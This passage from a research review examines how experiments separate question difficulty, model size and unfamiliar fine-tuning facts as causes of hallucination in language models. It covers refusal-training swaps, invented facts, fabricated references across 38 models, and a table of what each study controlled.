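Asking a model that knows the answer and one that doesn't the same question keeps the question's difficulty constant. But two models usually also differ in general ability, and Ashuach and colleagues found that they don't often disagree.

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing a model with a copy of itself that they retrained on edited text. This design still needs a control for chance, because they chose only OpenBookQA questions that the original 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. A copy retrained on the *unedited* text got only 78.0% of them right. Comparing the edited-text copy with the original model would have put the effect of the relevant documents at about 35 percentage points, but comparing it with the unedited-text copy puts the effect at about 13.

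Researchers could swap fine-tuning sets between two models. Suppose model A knows the facts in one set, and model B knows the facts in another. If B's set is simply harder, both models should do worse after training on it. If the harm comes from training on facts a model doesn't know, each model should do worse after training on the other model's set. The PaLM experiment couldn't test this because it used only one model.

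*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) reports part of such a swap. The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times and counted the answer as known only if all ten replies were right. They then trained the model to answer the questions it knew and decline the rest. For comparison, they also trained Llama on sets that reflected the knowledge of two other models of about the same size, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B. The "truthful" column below counts both right answers and refusals of questions that Llama didn't know.

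| Training set reflects the knowledge of | Right | Wrong | Declined, answer unknown | Declined, answer known | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 61.9% |

Llama was most truthful after training on its own set. This may be because the set matched what Llama knew, but Mistral's and Baichuan's sets also contained more refusals, which taught Llama to decline more often. After training on its own set, Llama declined 84% of the questions it didn't know and 43% of those it did. The figures were 92% and 61% with Mistral's set, and 97% and 81% with Baichuan's. In all three cases, the odds of declining were about seven times as high for an unknown question as for a known one.

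The borrowed sets therefore changed how often Llama declined, but hardly changed how well it chose which questions to decline. This fits the evidence that models of similar size tend to fail on the same questions. A fairer test would put the same number of refusals in every set. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training on unknown facts causes fabrication, because refusals replaced those facts in the training sets.

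### Random assignment and invented facts

Another way to control for difficulty is to choose at random which facts to include in the training data, so that included and excluded facts are equally hard on average. Wei and colleagues did this with the texts they inserted into pretraining data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a model's entire training data. They trained small models from scratch on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, such as an album's track names, and held back every fact about a random selection of subjects.

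The largest model, after the longest training, gave false answers to about 5% of questions about facts it had seen. Every model gave false answers to at least 50% of questions about facts withheld from training. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the facts the models saw were chosen at random. But the models had to answer every question, so the experiment doesn't test abstention.

Few researchers can control all of a model's training data, but they can use invented facts to study models that others have pretrained. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because these contain unfamiliar names and might conflict with the model's existing knowledge. Later work suggests that at least the concern about unfamiliar names was justified.

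In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of 10,000 invented places, random codes damaged known facts only about a fifth as much as names like Bergadena did. An experiment that used only codes would therefore have missed most of the harm.

There is less evidence about claims that contradict what a model knows. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online forum post, describes fine-tuning Llama 3 models on tens of thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter. A probe then scored 40 unrelated true and false statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The table gives the difference in average score between the true and false statements for the 8-billion-parameter model.

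| Fine-tuning data | Difference between true and false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.78 |
| A false report of a new dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| False claims that results in mathematics depend on location | 0.67 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.75 |

Training on any of the three false claims made it harder for the probe to separate true statements from false ones. Two of the three control sets had almost no effect, but the third, mathematics problems with no deliberate falsehoods, had about as large an effect as the false claims. The cause may therefore be unusual training material rather than falsehood. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model gave more false answers, because the probe measures hidden states.

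Dang and colleagues avoided both of Gekhman and colleagues' concerns by inventing the known people as well as the unknown ones, but invented people lack the patterns found among real ones. A model that doesn't know where a real person studied may be able to make an informed guess from the person's nationality and profession, and training on that fact may affect the model differently than training on an invented one.

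### Do larger models fabricate less?

A larger model can store more facts, so it should have fewer knowledge gaps, and the same fine-tuning set should contain fewer facts that it doesn't know. If larger models fabricate less, the reason could be that fine-tuning exposes them to fewer unfamiliar facts, but it could also be that they have fewer knowledge gaps, better training data or more careful later training.

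*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* repeated the TriviaQA refusal experiment with larger Llama 2 models. It built each training set around what the model being trained knew, so the fine-tuning set changed along with model size.

| Llama 2 model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 28.6% | 6.0% | 65.4% | 8% |
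| 13 billion parameters | 33.9% | 7.2% | 58.9% | 11% |
| 70 billion parameters | 57.8% | 8.7% | 33.5% | 21% |

The largest model gave twice as many right answers as the smallest, but when it failed to give a right answer, it was more than twice as likely to give a false one. The larger models knew more of the answers, so their training sets contained fewer refusals, which probably made them less likely to decline. This, rather than size itself, may explain the higher rate of false answers.

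Researchers who use real facts can't easily avoid this problem. If they train a small and a large model on the same facts, a smaller share will be unknown to the large one. If they give both models sets that are half unknown, as Kaplan and colleagues did, the large model's unknown facts will probably be more obscure. Researchers can keep both the facts and the unknown share the same by using invented facts. After one epoch in Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the model with 32 billion parameters had lost a larger share of its accuracy on the affected attribute than the one with 1.5 billion. That comparison gives no sign that the harm disappears in larger models, although it covers only one family of models.

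### Would a large enough model know the rare facts?

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. They took questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fitted the points closely, with an R² of 0.98.

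The paper gives two estimates from such lines. In the introduction, a model might need a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) to be competitive on rare facts, while in a later section a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸). The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion, about 300 times as many as the smallest. The line must be extended by another factor of nearly 6,000 to reach a quadrillion and nearly 6 million to reach a quintillion, so a small change in its slope would change the estimate greatly.

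The estimate also assumes that only model size changes, but later developers changed the training data and methods too. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had stored most of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from little-viewed Wikipedia pages, though it couldn't always recall them. Google hasn't published the model's size, and the questions differ from those in Natural Questions, so this isn't a direct test of the estimate. But it suggests the BLOOM trend was too pessimistic for later models.

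Hron and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of how rare a fact is by presenting every fact equally often. Their models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a fixed set of facts, larger models and those trained for longer made fewer errors. But when the set grew from about 6.5 million facts to 65 million, models of the same size made more errors after the same number of passes through the data, because they had more to memorise. More training text usually improves a language model's predictions, and Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text differs because it repeats many facts.

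Reducing errors on seen facts to 5% took at least 20 passes through the data and a model about ten times the size given by a standard rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The long training also made models worse at guessing facts they hadn't seen. When the largest model always chose the most probable answer instead of sampling, its error rate on seen facts fell further, to about 1.5%. But it then gave fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

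Hron and colleagues also report that the errors of larger models are harder to detect, but detectors could score worse on larger models simply because those models make fewer errors. The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common errors are. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5 when half the answers are false, but only about 0.05 when 5% are.

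### Fabricated references in 38 models

In a newer study, *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 full-size models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated checker, from a service that Smith co-founded, compared each reference with catalogues of published work. The checker agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real. Each reference then received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance.

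For 16 models with published sizes, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

score = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the score between 0 and 1. *S* stands in for how often the training text mentions the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. According to the formula, making a model ten times larger raises its score as much as choosing a topic with roughly 1,600 times as many works.

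Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of works for another 18%. Much of the rest must come from other differences between models, since scores differed by up to 0.23 among models with the same number of parameters.

Within the Llama family, fabrication fell with model size. The checker couldn't confirm 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model, 18% from the 70-billion one and 13% from the 405-billion one. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. The papers that larger models recalled correctly were also more obscure. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

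Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, the rarest topic, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the estimate of a quadrillion, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

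Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show causes, because they didn't control the training data and larger models may also have been trained on better data. Their measure of topic frequency is tied to the number of possible right answers. A request for ten references on climate change has more than a million, while a request about rural school dropout has only a few dozen, so the rarer topic is harder even for a model trained on everything written about both. The prompt also told models to provide only the list, which discouraged them from replying that they couldn't list ten references.

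Larger models may even make some errors more often. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that hallucination caused by a more popular competing fact increased with the logarithm of model size. The comparison included Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which share their training text, so differences in data can't explain the trend among those models. Perhaps larger models learn the popular association more strongly, in which case greater size could reduce errors from missing facts but increase errors from confusing a fact with a more popular one.

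### What each study controlled

Question difficulty can't explain all the evidence, because some researchers kept the questions the same or chose at random which facts a model saw. Each design still left something uncontrolled.

| Study | Changed | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, retraining | Whether pretraining included the relevant documents | Questions and model size | Amount of text and number of training steps |
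| Nadkarni and colleagues | Relevant documents in one stretch of pretraining | Questions, starting checkpoint and amount of text | What the model had learned earlier and would learn later |
| Wei and colleagues | Number of copies of each inserted text | Average difficulty, through random choice | Whether inserted texts behave like ordinary ones |
| Hron and colleagues | Model size, number of facts and length of training | Form of the facts and how often each appears per pass | Resemblance to ordinary text |
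| Gekhman and colleagues | Share of Unknown facts in fine-tuning | Model, set size and mix of question types | Obscurity of the facts within each type |
| Ren and colleagues | Answers to questions the model got wrong | Model and questions | How far training has to change the model |
| Dang and colleagues | Whether fine-tuning concerned people the model had read about | Type of question and style of the invented facts | Resemblance to real facts |
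| Kaplan and colleagues, invented places | Form of the new names | Model, number of facts and training settings | Whether the model treats codes as a separate kind of question |
| Becker and colleagues | Share of known claims in long answers | Model, prompts and number of refusals | Length of the answers and type of claim |
| *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* | Which model's knowledge determined the refusals | Model and questions | Number of refusals |
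| Smith and colleagues | Nothing; they compared existing models | Prompt and topics | Training data, later training and number of possible right answers |

Model size also limits how far the fine-tuning results apply. Gekhman and colleagues used the middle of five PaLM 2 sizes, and most of the other controlled studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Dang and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and Ren and colleagues up to 70 billion, but neither team measured abstention. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger and go through far more training after SFT. None of these experiments shows how much such a model would fabricate after fine-tuning on a given share of unknown facts.
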